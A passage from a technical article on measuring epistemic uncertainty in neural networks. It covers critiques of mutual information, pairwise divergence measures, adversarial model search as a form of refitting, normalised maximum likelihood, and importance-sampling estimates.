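If the standard deviations are equal, this reduces to $(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. (The appendix omits the 2 in the denominator, which doubles the epistemic part relative to the aleatoric part.) Two predictions whose means are two standard deviations apart then have a divergence of 2 nats. An alternative with the same mean as the reference but a tenth of its standard deviation has a divergence of 47 nats. As in classification, an overconfident model can score higher than one that makes a clearly different prediction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation also have upper limits for Gaussians.

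### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Their main example compares two states of knowledge about a coin. In the first, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In the second, the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The mutual information is 0.28 bits in the first state and 1.00 bit in the second (a bit is 0.69 nats). Wimmer and colleagues think the first state should score higher, because a person in it knows nothing about the coin, whereas someone who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities knows a great deal. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

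They set out several properties a good measure should have. It should be highest when all probabilities are equally plausible. It should rise when the plausible values spread out around an unchanged mean, and stay the same when they all shift together. Mutual information fails the last requirement, though only slightly in their example. They compare a uniform spread between 0.30 and 0.70 with one between 0.45 and 0.85 and report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second value is too high. Alamri and colleagues give 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats) for the same two cases.

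Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates the requirement about spreading, but under their own definition it does not. Spreading the plausible values around the same mean leaves total entropy unchanged and lowers the average entropy of the individual models, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, must rise. Their example changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not test the requirement.

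No measure can rise with every such spread and also be highest when all probabilities are equally plausible. Suppose we toss the coin about which nothing is known, then replace its probability of heads with 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. This spreads each plausible value out to 0 and 1 without changing the mean, and the result is the coin with either two heads or two tails. A measure that always rises with spreading must therefore be higher for this coin than for the original one, as mutual information is.

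The remaining disagreement is about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two definitions in use. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum for the coin that has either two heads or two tails. If it is the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum for the same coin, because only two are left. Adversarial model search looks for disagreement, so the criticism that mutual information measures conflict is a weak objection to using it there.

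There are also positive reasons to keep it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that for a Bayesian predictor, the mutual information equals the expected regret under the logarithmic loss. This regret is the average extra loss from predicting with the model average instead of the true model, if the true model is a random draw from the posterior. For both coins, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, the average extra loss is 0.69 nats, because the true model would predict the toss perfectly. If any bias is equally plausible, the average extra loss is only 0.19 nats, because many of those coins are nearly fair and a 50% prediction is almost right for them.

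*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives another interpretation, defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce. Mutual information is the expected information gain from an experiment. For example, one toss shows whether a coin has two heads or two tails, but reveals little about a coin that could have any bias.

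Both defences depend on the posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. If every plausible model makes the same mistake, the mutual information is zero. Alamri and colleagues represent this shared error by adding a "grounding" term for the divergence between the model average and the true probabilities. Nobody can calculate this term in practice, because the true probabilities are unknown.

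More training data does not always reduce mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as the mutual information and as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs a case without noise in which the mutual information stays at $\log 2$ however many examples of the usual kind are added, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. The lion photograph could be such a case, if more photographs of ordinary cats and dogs would never show which of its features should decide the label. A labelled photograph in which those features conflict would show this.

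### Do the two parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also object to splitting total uncertainty into a sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part is an average over models that may be wrong, so it only estimates the real randomness. For the coin about which nothing is known, it is 0.72 bits, although the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other then gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the outcome is partly random.

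Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on handwritten digits and small photographs. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the images, but in three of four cases the estimate started high and fell. When they reduced the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low.

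These results don't test the measure separately from the networks it was applied to. Ten networks that all learned the same features will have low mutual information even if the measure is sound. Wimmer and colleagues themselves found that how the networks were produced made a large difference. For shapes unlike anything in the training data, the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble.

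### Comparing models in pairs

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, trace the problem to the model average. Mutual information compares each model with $\bar p$ as if $\bar p$ were the truth, but there may be no plausible model that predicts $\bar p$. If two models with equal weights predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), which neither of them predicts. The paper proposes comparing the models with one another instead. The expected pairwise KL divergence averages over two independent draws from the posterior:

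$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w}) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \bar p) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})$$

This is the epistemic uncertainty of a given network, averaged over all the networks one might have been given. The first term on the right is the mutual information, and the second is the reverse mutual information. For the two models above, these terms are 0.46 and 0.77 nats, which add up to 1.23 nats.

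The paper tested the measure on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes that the classifiers had not learned. The score was the chance that a random unfamiliar photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise measure raised the score from 0.682 to 0.720. With an ensemble of different pre-trained networks, it made almost no difference (0.717 and 0.718). It lowered that ensemble's score from 0.890 to 0.880 on a set of familiar objects that classifiers tend to get wrong.

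The pairwise measure does not rank the two coins as Wimmer and colleagues want. It is 0.5 nats for the coin about which nothing is known and infinite for the coin with two heads or two tails. Alamri and colleagues show that the measure becomes infinite whenever some plausible models, but not all, rule out a class. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a version that replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and so cannot exceed 1 bit. Pairwise measures also take longer to compute. Ten networks require 90 comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of networks, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) points out.

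### Changing the loss

Other researchers responded to the criticism by replacing entropy. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each label separately and includes measures based on variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) builds a wider family of measures from losses that are lowest, on average, when one reports the true probabilities, such as logarithmic loss and squared error.

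Alamri and colleagues argue that this turns the dispute into a choice of loss. The logarithmic loss leads to mutual information, and squared error leads to the variance of the models' predictions. Variance stays the same when all the predictions shift together, as Wimmer and colleagues require, but it is still higher for the coin with two heads or two tails (0.25) than for the coin about which nothing is known (0.083). They also prove that only quadratic measures such as variance are unaffected by shifts. With two classes, no quadratic measure can impose an unlimited penalty on a model that expects something almost impossible, so no measure can have both properties.

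### Which measure works best

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) classifies measures of predictive uncertainty by which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown true model. Three options for each give nine measures, including mutual information, the pairwise KL divergence and the expected divergence from a given network. The paper compares them on four image datasets using ensembles of ten networks.

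When a single network made the predictions, the expected divergence from that network detected its mistakes best. This supports the choice Schweighofer and colleagues made for adversarial models, but the advantage was small. In a test where the system could decline its most uncertain predictions, the accuracy score was 88.23 with this measure and 88.12 with mutual information, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. The choice of measure mattered more when the ensemble average made the predictions, with a score of 90.07 for mutual information and 89.17 for the divergence from one member.

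In 15 of 16 pairings, the epistemic measures were worse than total or aleatoric uncertainty at detecting images from another dataset. They did better on moderately corrupted images. In a test of choosing which handwritten digits people should label next, mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures and the pairwise KL divergence was among the worst. All the comparisons used separately trained networks, so none of the measures could reflect a disagreement that was absent from the whole ensemble.

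## How the search is carried out

Schweighofer and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. They look for the change $\delta$ to the reference weights $w$ that most alters the prediction at the test point while staying within the slack $\gamma$.

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, w+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w+\delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \le \gamma$$

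The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the search may make. It can include changes to any weight, only changes to the last layer, or only changes up to a certain size. The search does not use the threshold $\Lambda$ from the definition. It looks for the largest divergence it can reach, which can then be compared with $\Lambda$.

Plain gradient descent has no way to respect a limit, so Schweighofer and colleagues add the limit to the objective, multiplied by a penalty weight $c$:

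$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, w+\delta)\big) + c\,\big(\log p(w+\delta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) + \gamma\big)$$

The term in brackets after $c$ is the slack, which is positive while the model stays within the limit and negative once the model violates it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker theorem justifies the combined objective. At a solution of the constrained problem, the gradient of this objective is zero for some $c \ge 0$. That value is not known in advance, so the search starts with a small $c$ and raises it.

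Schweighofer and colleagues call this a penalty method, but it differs from the textbook version, in which the penalty is zero as long as the limit holds. Here, fitting the training data better improves the objective even when the model is well within the limit. If $c$ kept rising, the best solution would move back towards the best fit, not to the limit. A run therefore produces models with many different trade-offs between disagreement and fit, and the algorithm has to save the right one during the run.

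### The algorithm line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper minimises instead of maximising, so the signs are reversed. It also uses the mean training loss in place of the log posterior. Its ten lines do the following:

- Line 1 makes two copies of the reference weights, a working copy $\tilde{w}$ and a saved copy $\breve{w}$, and sets $c$ to its starting value $c_0$.
- Line 2 starts a loop that runs $M$ times.
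- Line 3 computes $L_{\text{pen}}$, the working copy's mean training loss minus the most that the slack allows, $L_{\text{ref}} + \gamma$, where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's loss.
- Line 4 computes $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is minus the divergence between the two predictions at the test point.
- Line 5 adds them up: $L = L_{\text{adv}} + c\,L_{\text{pen}}$.
- Line 6 changes the working copy by gradient steps that reduce $L$.
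- Lines 7 and 8 save the working copy if it meets the limit ($L_{\text{pen}} \le 0$) and disagrees more than any earlier model.
- Line 9 raises $c$, and line 10 returns the saved copy after the last round.

Line 7 as printed saves a model when $L_{\text{adv}}$ is larger than all previous values, but it should save one when $L_{\text{adv}}$ is smaller than all previous values. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative divergence, so a larger value means less disagreement. The two copies are identical at the start, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ starts at 0, its highest possible value. No later model could exceed that, so the printed rule would return a model at most one update away from the reference.

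The order of the lines is also wrong. Lines 3 and 4 measure the weights before the update, but line 8 saves the weights after it, so the search should measure the new weights again before saving them. Neither mistake would affect the uncertainty estimates in the experiments, because those estimates use every model the search passes through.

### What changes in practice

To avoid finding the same model repeatedly, Schweighofer and colleagues run one search per class. For a target class $t$, the search replaces the negative divergence with $-\log p(t \mid x, \tilde{w})$, the surprisal of that class at the test point. This takes ten searches for ten digits and 1,000 for the classes of ImageNet, unless one tries only the classes to which the reference model assigns the highest probabilities. In segmentation, the target is a whole mask, with a label for every pixel. A target also gives the search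 a direction from the first step, when the gradient of the KL divergence is still zero.

In regression, the alternatives to a prediction are higher or lower values, so Schweighofer and colleagues run two searches, one that pushes the prediction up and one that pushes it down. They first add a small number to the output layer's bias, because here too the gradient would otherwise be zero at the start.

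A model that violates the limit can pass the mini-batch check by luck, and the chance of this happening at least once grows as the check is repeated. If a search goes through 50 models that all violate the limit, and each has a 10% chance of drawing a lucky batch, the chance that at least one passes is 99.5%. Because the search saves the model that disagrees most, it is more likely to save one of these models, since violating the limit makes it easier to disagree.

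For ImageNet, the search changes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Schweighofer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that image classifiers learn useful features even when their predictions rely on spurious ones, so that retraining the last layer is enough to change how much the predictions rely on each. Searching only this layer takes much less computation, because each image's features stay the same and need computing only once.

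Restricting the search to the last layer also limits what it can find. With the features fixed, both the training loss and the surprisal of the target class are convex in the last layer's weights, so for any given $c$ there is a single basin. The main argument for adversarial models was that ordinary training misses whole modes of the posterior. In the ImageNet experiments, however, the search could only reach more distant parts of the reference model's basin and could not find a network that had learned different features.

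### Settings and cost

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting penalty weight $c_0$ | 6 | 1 |
| Growth of $c$ | doubles every 14 steps | 1% per step |
| Length of a search | two passes through the training data | 50 or 100 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| GPU time per input | about 4 seconds | about 45 seconds |

Both searches use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Schweighofer and colleagues chose the ImageNet learning rate and growth rate with a small grid search on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A (photographs of familiar objects that classifiers tend to get wrong). They then reported results on both datasets, among other benchmarks, so their scores on these two may be somewhat optimistic.

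The 45 seconds on A100 and A40 GPUs cover the searches for all the classes, so a single search takes about a twentieth of a second. The MNIST runs used older, slower hardware. Running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A takes less computation than training one more network for a deep ensemble, but those datasets contain only several thousand images. At 45 seconds per image, a service would need well over a year on one GPU to run QUAM on a million photographs.

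### A targeted search is a refit

A little algebra shows what a targeted search does. Let $\ell_k(\tilde{w})$ be the loss on training example $k$, and let $N$ be the number of examples. The search minimises

$$-\log p(t \mid x, \tilde{w}) + c\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell_k(\tilde{w}) - L_{\text{ref}} - \gamma\right).$$

The terms $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $\gamma$ don't depend on $\tilde{w}$, so dropping them leaves the solution unchanged. So does multiplying everything by the positive number $N/c$, which gives

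$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ell_k(\tilde{w}) + \frac{N}{c}\,\big(-\log p(t \mid x, \tilde{w})\big).$$

This is the ordinary training loss for a dataset that contains the original examples and many extra copies of the test point, $N/c$ in total, all with the chosen label $t$. A targeted search therefore continues training the reference model on this enlarged dataset.

On MNIST, with 60,000 examples and a starting weight of 6, the test point initially counts as 10,000 examples, a seventh of the enlarged dataset. This count halves every 14 steps and falls below one after 196. Schweighofer and colleagues don't report the batch size, although they have published scripts that rerun the MNIST experiments. With batches of 128 images, two passes through the data would take about 940 steps, so the test point would count for less than one training example for nearly four fifths of the run.

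On ImageNet the starting weight is 1, so the test point counts about 1.28 million times, as much as all the training photographs together. It still counts about 780,000 times after 50 steps and about 470,000 times after 100. At a growth rate of 1% per step, the count would take about 1,400 steps to fall to one. The fastest growth rate in the grid search, 15% per step, would have reduced it to about one in 100 steps, but the slower rate gave better benchmark results.

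Schweighofer and colleagues openly used such a refit in a toy example with 63 training points. To find out how well any network could fit those points while making a given prediction at a test point, they trained small networks on the sum of the mean training loss and the loss at the test point. The two terms have equal weight, so the test point counts 63 times as much as each training point.

### What keeps the model plausible

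Linear regression shows what the extra copies do, because one can solve for the refitted model exactly. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, uses a standard formula for adding a single labelled point. It extends easily to $n$ copies. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, $\hat{y}$ the original prediction at the test point, and

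$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

Statisticians call $h$ the leverage. It is small if the training inputs cover the direction of $x$ well and large if they barely cover it. Adding $n$ copies with label $y$ moves the prediction a fraction $nh/(1+nh)$ of the way from $\hat{y}$ to $y$, and it lowers the log likelihood of the training data by

$$\frac{n^2 h}{(1+nh)^2} \cdot \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} \text{ nats}.$$

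Take a target one noise standard deviation from the original prediction:

| | Movement, 1 copy | Loss of fit, 1 copy | Movement, 10,000 copies | Loss of fit, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered input ($h = 0.01$) | 1% | 0.005 nats | 99% | 49 nats |
| Barely covered input ($h = 10$) | 91% | 0.04 nats | 100% | 0.05 nats |

With one copy, both models still fit well, and the prediction shows whether the data are compatible with the new label. With 10,000 copies, the prediction reaches the target for either input, and the two models differ only in how much fit they lose. An adversarial model found with a high count may still be plausible, but its changed prediction is not evidence of uncertainty until one has checked the fit.

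For classifiers there is a general bound. Suppose the refitted model scores no worse on the combined objective than the reference model does. Its mean training loss can then exceed the reference model's by at most

$$\frac{-\log p(t \mid x, w)}{c}.$$

If the reference model gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the numerator is 6.9 nats. On MNIST the bound starts at 1.15 nats per example, which is useless because guessing all ten digits with equal probability gives a loss of only 2.3. After seven doublings the bound is below 0.01. The MNIST search therefore first forces the new label onto the network, then returns to fitting the digits. Seeing the network still output the target label late in the run is much better evidence than seeing it do so near the start.

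The ImageNet search never reaches that point. After 100 steps, the bound is still about 2.6 nats per photograph, so the penalty guarantees very little. Other things also limit the damage. The search starts from a good model and stops early, and Adam rarely changes a weight by more than the learning rate in one step, which keeps the total change to about 0.1 per weight. That limit is not tight, because about 1,300 weights feed each class score. The copies also have less effect as the search succeeds. When the target class has a probability of 0.99, each copy contributes about a hundredth as much to the gradient on the class scores as it does when the probability is near zero.

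None of this ensures a good fit, so the search relies mainly on checking the training loss. The experiments do this by giving badly fitting models less weight in the final estimate.

### Adding the test point only once

Refitting with a labelled test point was an established idea before QUAM. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, describe a version that adds the point exactly once. For each possible label $y$, one adds the test point to the training set with that label, finds the best-fitting weights $\hat{w}_y$, and records the probability they give to $y$. Dividing by the sum turns these numbers into a prediction:

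$$p_{\text{NML}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \hat{w}_y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, \hat{w}_{y'})}$$

Researchers call this conditional, or predictive, normalised maximum likelihood (NML). Suppose the refits for the lion photograph give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.90. Dividing each by their sum, 1.89, gives a prediction of 52% cat and 48% dog. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the refits might give "dog" 0.99 but "cat" only 0.05, making the prediction 95% dog.

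The logarithm of the sum measures uncertainty. It equals the regret, which is the prediction's extra surprisal compared with that of someone who knew the right label in advance but had to fit the same kind of model without knowing which example was the test point. The regret is the same for every label. Any other prediction would give some label a lower probability and have a larger regret if that label were right, so this prediction has the smallest worst-case regret. The regret is 0.64 nats for the lion, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes, and 0.04 for the dog. In linear regression it is $\log(1+h)$.

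A QUAM search with $c = N$ solves the same refitting problem as NML. With a single copy, the earlier bound implies that the refitted model's likelihood on the original training data is at least $p(t \mid x, w)$ times that of the best-fitting model. If the best-fitting model gives a label a probability of 0.001, the refitted model has a relative likelihood of at least 0.001. NML therefore needs no slack. But *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) points out that NML has no standard Bayesian interpretation, whereas QUAM uses its models to estimate a posterior average.

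Adding one copy of a test image to the training set is often enough to change the prediction for that image. In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Then, for every test image and every possible label, they added the image with that label to the training set and fine-tuned the network's last layers for ten passes through the enlarged set. The original network labelled 91.8% of the test images correctly. When they added each image with its true label, the refitted network got 98.8% right, so the one copy removed about 85% of the errors. True labels should be easier to learn than arbitrary ones, but many changes of label clearly need fewer than 10,000 copies. The NML prediction was no more accurate than the original network, but it was much better at avoiding large losses.

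A very flexible network can learn any label for one added point. Every refit then gives its own label a probability near 1, so the NML prediction is uniform whatever the input. Ng and colleagues call this the infinity problem. Adding more copies of the point makes it worse, so the problem applies to QUAM as well. Zhou and Levine suggest keeping the refit close to the trained weights or regularising it more strongly. Ng and colleagues penalise changes in the weights and in the network's outputs on the training inputs. They compare the new outputs with the old ones rather than with the true labels, because a network that hasn't finished training could otherwise change just by improving its fit.

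Exact refitting is also slow. Zhou and Levine found that one pass of fine-tuning took about 14 seconds per input with a small network on MNIST and 102 seconds with a larger one on CIFAR-10. Their method cut these times to 0.08 and 0.37 seconds by replacing the training set with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The method was better calibrated than the corresponding Bayesian averages on badly corrupted images, but it was underconfident on normal ones.

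Ng and colleagues avoid the refit by estimating its result from one linear step, which takes about 0.016 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. For 20 test images, each paired with all ten labels, their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the results of actual fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the same penalties as the approximation, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the estimates match unrestricted refits. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a formula for refitting a single layer, which one can apply to the last layer of a trained network.

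### Searches without a target label

Other methods look for freedom in the weights without choosing a label for the test point. For small changes, one can even solve the constrained problem on paper. Let $g$ be the gradient of a numerical prediction with respect to the weights, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the log posterior falls in each direction. The largest change in the prediction within a total slack of $\gamma$ nats is then approximately

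$$\sqrt{2\gamma\, g^\top H^{-1} g}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the standard deviation that the Laplace approximation gives. An adversarial search would therefore rank inputs in the same order as Laplace as long as the changes are small. It can add information only where the network's behaviour departs from this approximation, so it has to take actual steps.

The formula breaks down when some directions are almost flat, because it divides by a curvature close to zero. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, argue that these directions are the ones that matter, since moving along them changes predictions but hardly affects the training loss. They find the $m$ directions of highest curvature, discard them, and measure how much of the gradient remains:

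$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \left\| U_m^\top g \right\|$$

The columns of $U_m$ are the remaining, flatter directions. To a first approximation, the score is the largest change in the prediction that a step of length one can cause among models that fit about equally well. The score doesn't produce a contradicting model, but it takes little computation, since the directions are computed only once and each new input then needs a single gradient.

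On four small datasets, Madras and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.87 between the score and the spread of predictions among 20 separately trained networks. The score can therefore be used in place of an ensemble, but this agreement is no evidence that it finds disagreements an ensemble misses. The score is sensitive to the choice of $m$, because a value that is too low includes directions that the data constrain, and a value that is too high leaves out directions that they don't. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) reports the same sensitivity and finds a suitable $m$ when there is a clear gap between the large and small curvatures.

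Anti-regularised ensembles change how the networks are trained in the first place. Ordinary weight decay keeps weights small. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, instead make the weights as large as the data allow. Each network minimises

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \log w_k^2,$$

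where $d$ is the number of weights. After every batch, $\lambda$ is set by a simple rule: it is 1 if the training loss is at or below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The weights grow while the fit is good enough and stop growing when it isn't. This comes closer to enforcing a slack than QUAM's penalty does, because the pressure to disagree switches off as soon as the model exceeds the limit.

For linear networks, de Mathelin and colleagues show that the extra variation goes mainly to weights on features that hardly vary in the training data. Changing these weights has little effect on predictions for the training examples but can greatly change the prediction for an input in which those features are strong. The same ensemble is used for every input and needs no search at test time, but it is not trained to disagree about any particular input. Its members could also all reach the same solution,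 although this never happened in the experiments.

*Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and Mougeot, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, measures variety directly instead of relying on large weights. It searches for the most spread-out distribution of weights that still gives networks that fit the data. On a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the method ranked in the top three in every configuration when compared with more than thirty other methods.

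### Low-rank adapters and language models

In large models, the search needs to be limited to a smaller set of weights. One option is to search only the weights of a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, so that fine-tuning changes only a small fraction of the parameters. Schweighofer and colleagues suggested in 2023 that efficient fine-tuning methods could reduce the compute needed for adversarial model search, but left this to future work. No published search of this kind appears to use adapters or examine a language model.

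Related work samples adapters instead of searching for one that disagrees. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes methods that place a posterior over the adapter's weights and average the predictions of several draws from it. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several adapters to one language model and computes their mutual information at every token. The adapters agree on most tokens in a computer program, such as brackets and indentation.

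Running a separate adversarial search for each class is impractical for a language model, because the next token can be any of tens of thousands. One would probably examine only the uncertain positions and a few likely alternatives at each. Checking the fit to the training data would also be harder, because someone who fine-tunes a language model usually has the fine-tuning examples but not the text from its original training. An adapter could match the reference model on those examples and still have lost much of what the model had learned before.

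## Turning the models found into an uncertainty estimate

A successful search shows that disagreement is possible, but epistemic uncertainty also depends on how much of the posterior disagrees. Write $D(\tilde w)$ for the divergence at the test point between the reference model and a network with weights $\tilde w$. The quantity to estimate is

$$v = \int D(\tilde w)\, p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde w.$$

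Networks 3 nats away from the reference contribute 1.5 nats to $v$ if they hold half of the posterior, and 0.000003 nats if they hold a millionth of it.

### Averaging over random draws

The simplest way to estimate $v$ is Monte Carlo integration, which draws $S$ networks from the posterior and averages their divergences. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is the posterior variance of $D$ divided by $S$.

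Being right on average is little comfort when $S$ is small. Suppose a majority of networks, with 95% of the posterior, have a divergence of 0.01 from the reference, and a minority, with the remaining 5%, have a divergence of 3. The true value is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 3 \approx 0.16.$$

Five independent draws all come from the majority with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%, which gives an estimate of 0.01. If one of the five comes from the minority, the estimate is 0.61, and no set of five draws gives an estimate near the true value of 0.16. It takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one minority network, and about 1,700 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value.

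### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws networks from another distribution, $q$, that favours the ones that matter most. It then multiplies each divergence by $p/q$ to correct for the change:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D(\tilde w_s)\,\frac{p(\tilde w_s \mid \mathcal{D})}{q(\tilde w_s)}, \qquad \tilde w_s \sim q.$$

So a network counts half as much if it turns up twice as often as it should. In the example, $q$ could take half its draws from each group. The correction then multiplies a majority network's value of 0.01 by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which gives 0.019, and a minority network's value of 3 by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which gives 0.3. The corrected values still average 0.16, but they are much closer together than the original ones.

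The variance of a single draw is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{D(\tilde w)\,p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})}{q(\tilde w)}\right)^{2}\right] - v^2.$$

It is zero if the fraction has the same value for every network, which happens when

$$q^*(\tilde w) = \frac{D(\tilde w)\,p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})}{v}.$$

The best sampling distribution is therefore proportional to the divergence times the posterior, and a single draw from it would give the exact answer. We can't use it directly because its formula contains the unknown $v$, but it shows where a good $q$ should concentrate its draws. Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling* that a $q$ close enough to the best one gives a lower variance than exact draws from the posterior.

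| Sampling distribution | Draws from the minority | Value of a majority draw | Value of a minority draw | Standard error, five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 5% | 0.01 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.019 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Divergence times posterior | 94% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Minority nearly missed | 0.1% | 0.0095 | 150 | 2.1 |

The last row illustrates a warning in *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. When $q$ almost never samples a region that matters, the few draws from that region get enormous weights.

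The appendix to Schweighofer and colleagues' paper illustrates this with a target made of two equal bell curves and a $q$ that matches only one of them. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, the variance of one draw is about 2,000, and at four standard deviations it is 2.2 million. This is easy to fix in one dimension, where doubling the width of $q$ reduces the variance from about 2,000 to less than 1. In weight space, however, a wide $q$ is itself a problem. If the posterior is Gaussian in 1,000 directions and $q$ is 10% too wide in each, the average of $(p/q)^2$ rises from 1 to about 4 million, and the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate rises with it. A search avoids this by locating the important regions first.

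### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Schweighofer and colleagues base their estimate on a bound for the error of importance sampling. Let $u(\tilde w) = D(\tilde w)\,p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})$. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - v)^2\big] \le \frac{4}{S}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{u(\tilde w)}{q(\tilde w)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Corollary 1 follows: if $u(\tilde w) \le c\,q(\tilde w)$ for every network and some constant $c$, the expected squared error is at most $4c^2/S$. The constant measures how badly $q$ undersamples the worst-covered region. In the example, $c$ is 3 for posterior draws, 0.3 for equal shares and 150 when $q$ nearly misses the minority. The lowest possible $c$ is $v$, which the best distribution achieves. So $q$ needs some probability wherever divergence times posterior is large, but the amount need not be exactly right.

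The proof cites a theorem by Akyildiz and Míguez (2019), in *Convergence rates for optimised adaptive importance samplers*, about a slightly different estimator. The formula for $\hat v$ requires the exact posterior density, including the unknown constant $p(\mathcal{D})$. Self-normalised importance sampling avoids the constant by dividing the weights by their sum:

$$\hat v_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_s \omega_s D(\tilde w_s)}{\sum_s \omega_s}, \qquad \omega_s = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \tilde w_s)\,p(\tilde w_s)}{q(\tilde w_s)}.$$

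The factor of 4 in Theorem 1 applies to this version. Akyildiz and Míguez remark that it can be dropped for the plain estimator, whose exact squared error is the variance formula above divided by $S$. Theorem 1 is therefore true but looser than necessary.

The two estimators also have different best sampling distributions. A self-normalised estimate depends on the relative weights of networks that disagree and networks that agree, so it needs draws of both kinds. Under $q^*$, 94% of draws come from the minority, and the probability that five draws all come from it is 74%. When that happens, their weights are equal and the estimate is 3 instead of 0.16. The best distribution for self-normalised sampling is proportional to $|D(\tilde w) - v|\,p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal{D})$, which in this example takes half the draws from each group.

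For a divergence that never exceeds $B$, Akyildiz and Míguez's theorem bounds the squared error of the self-normalised estimate by

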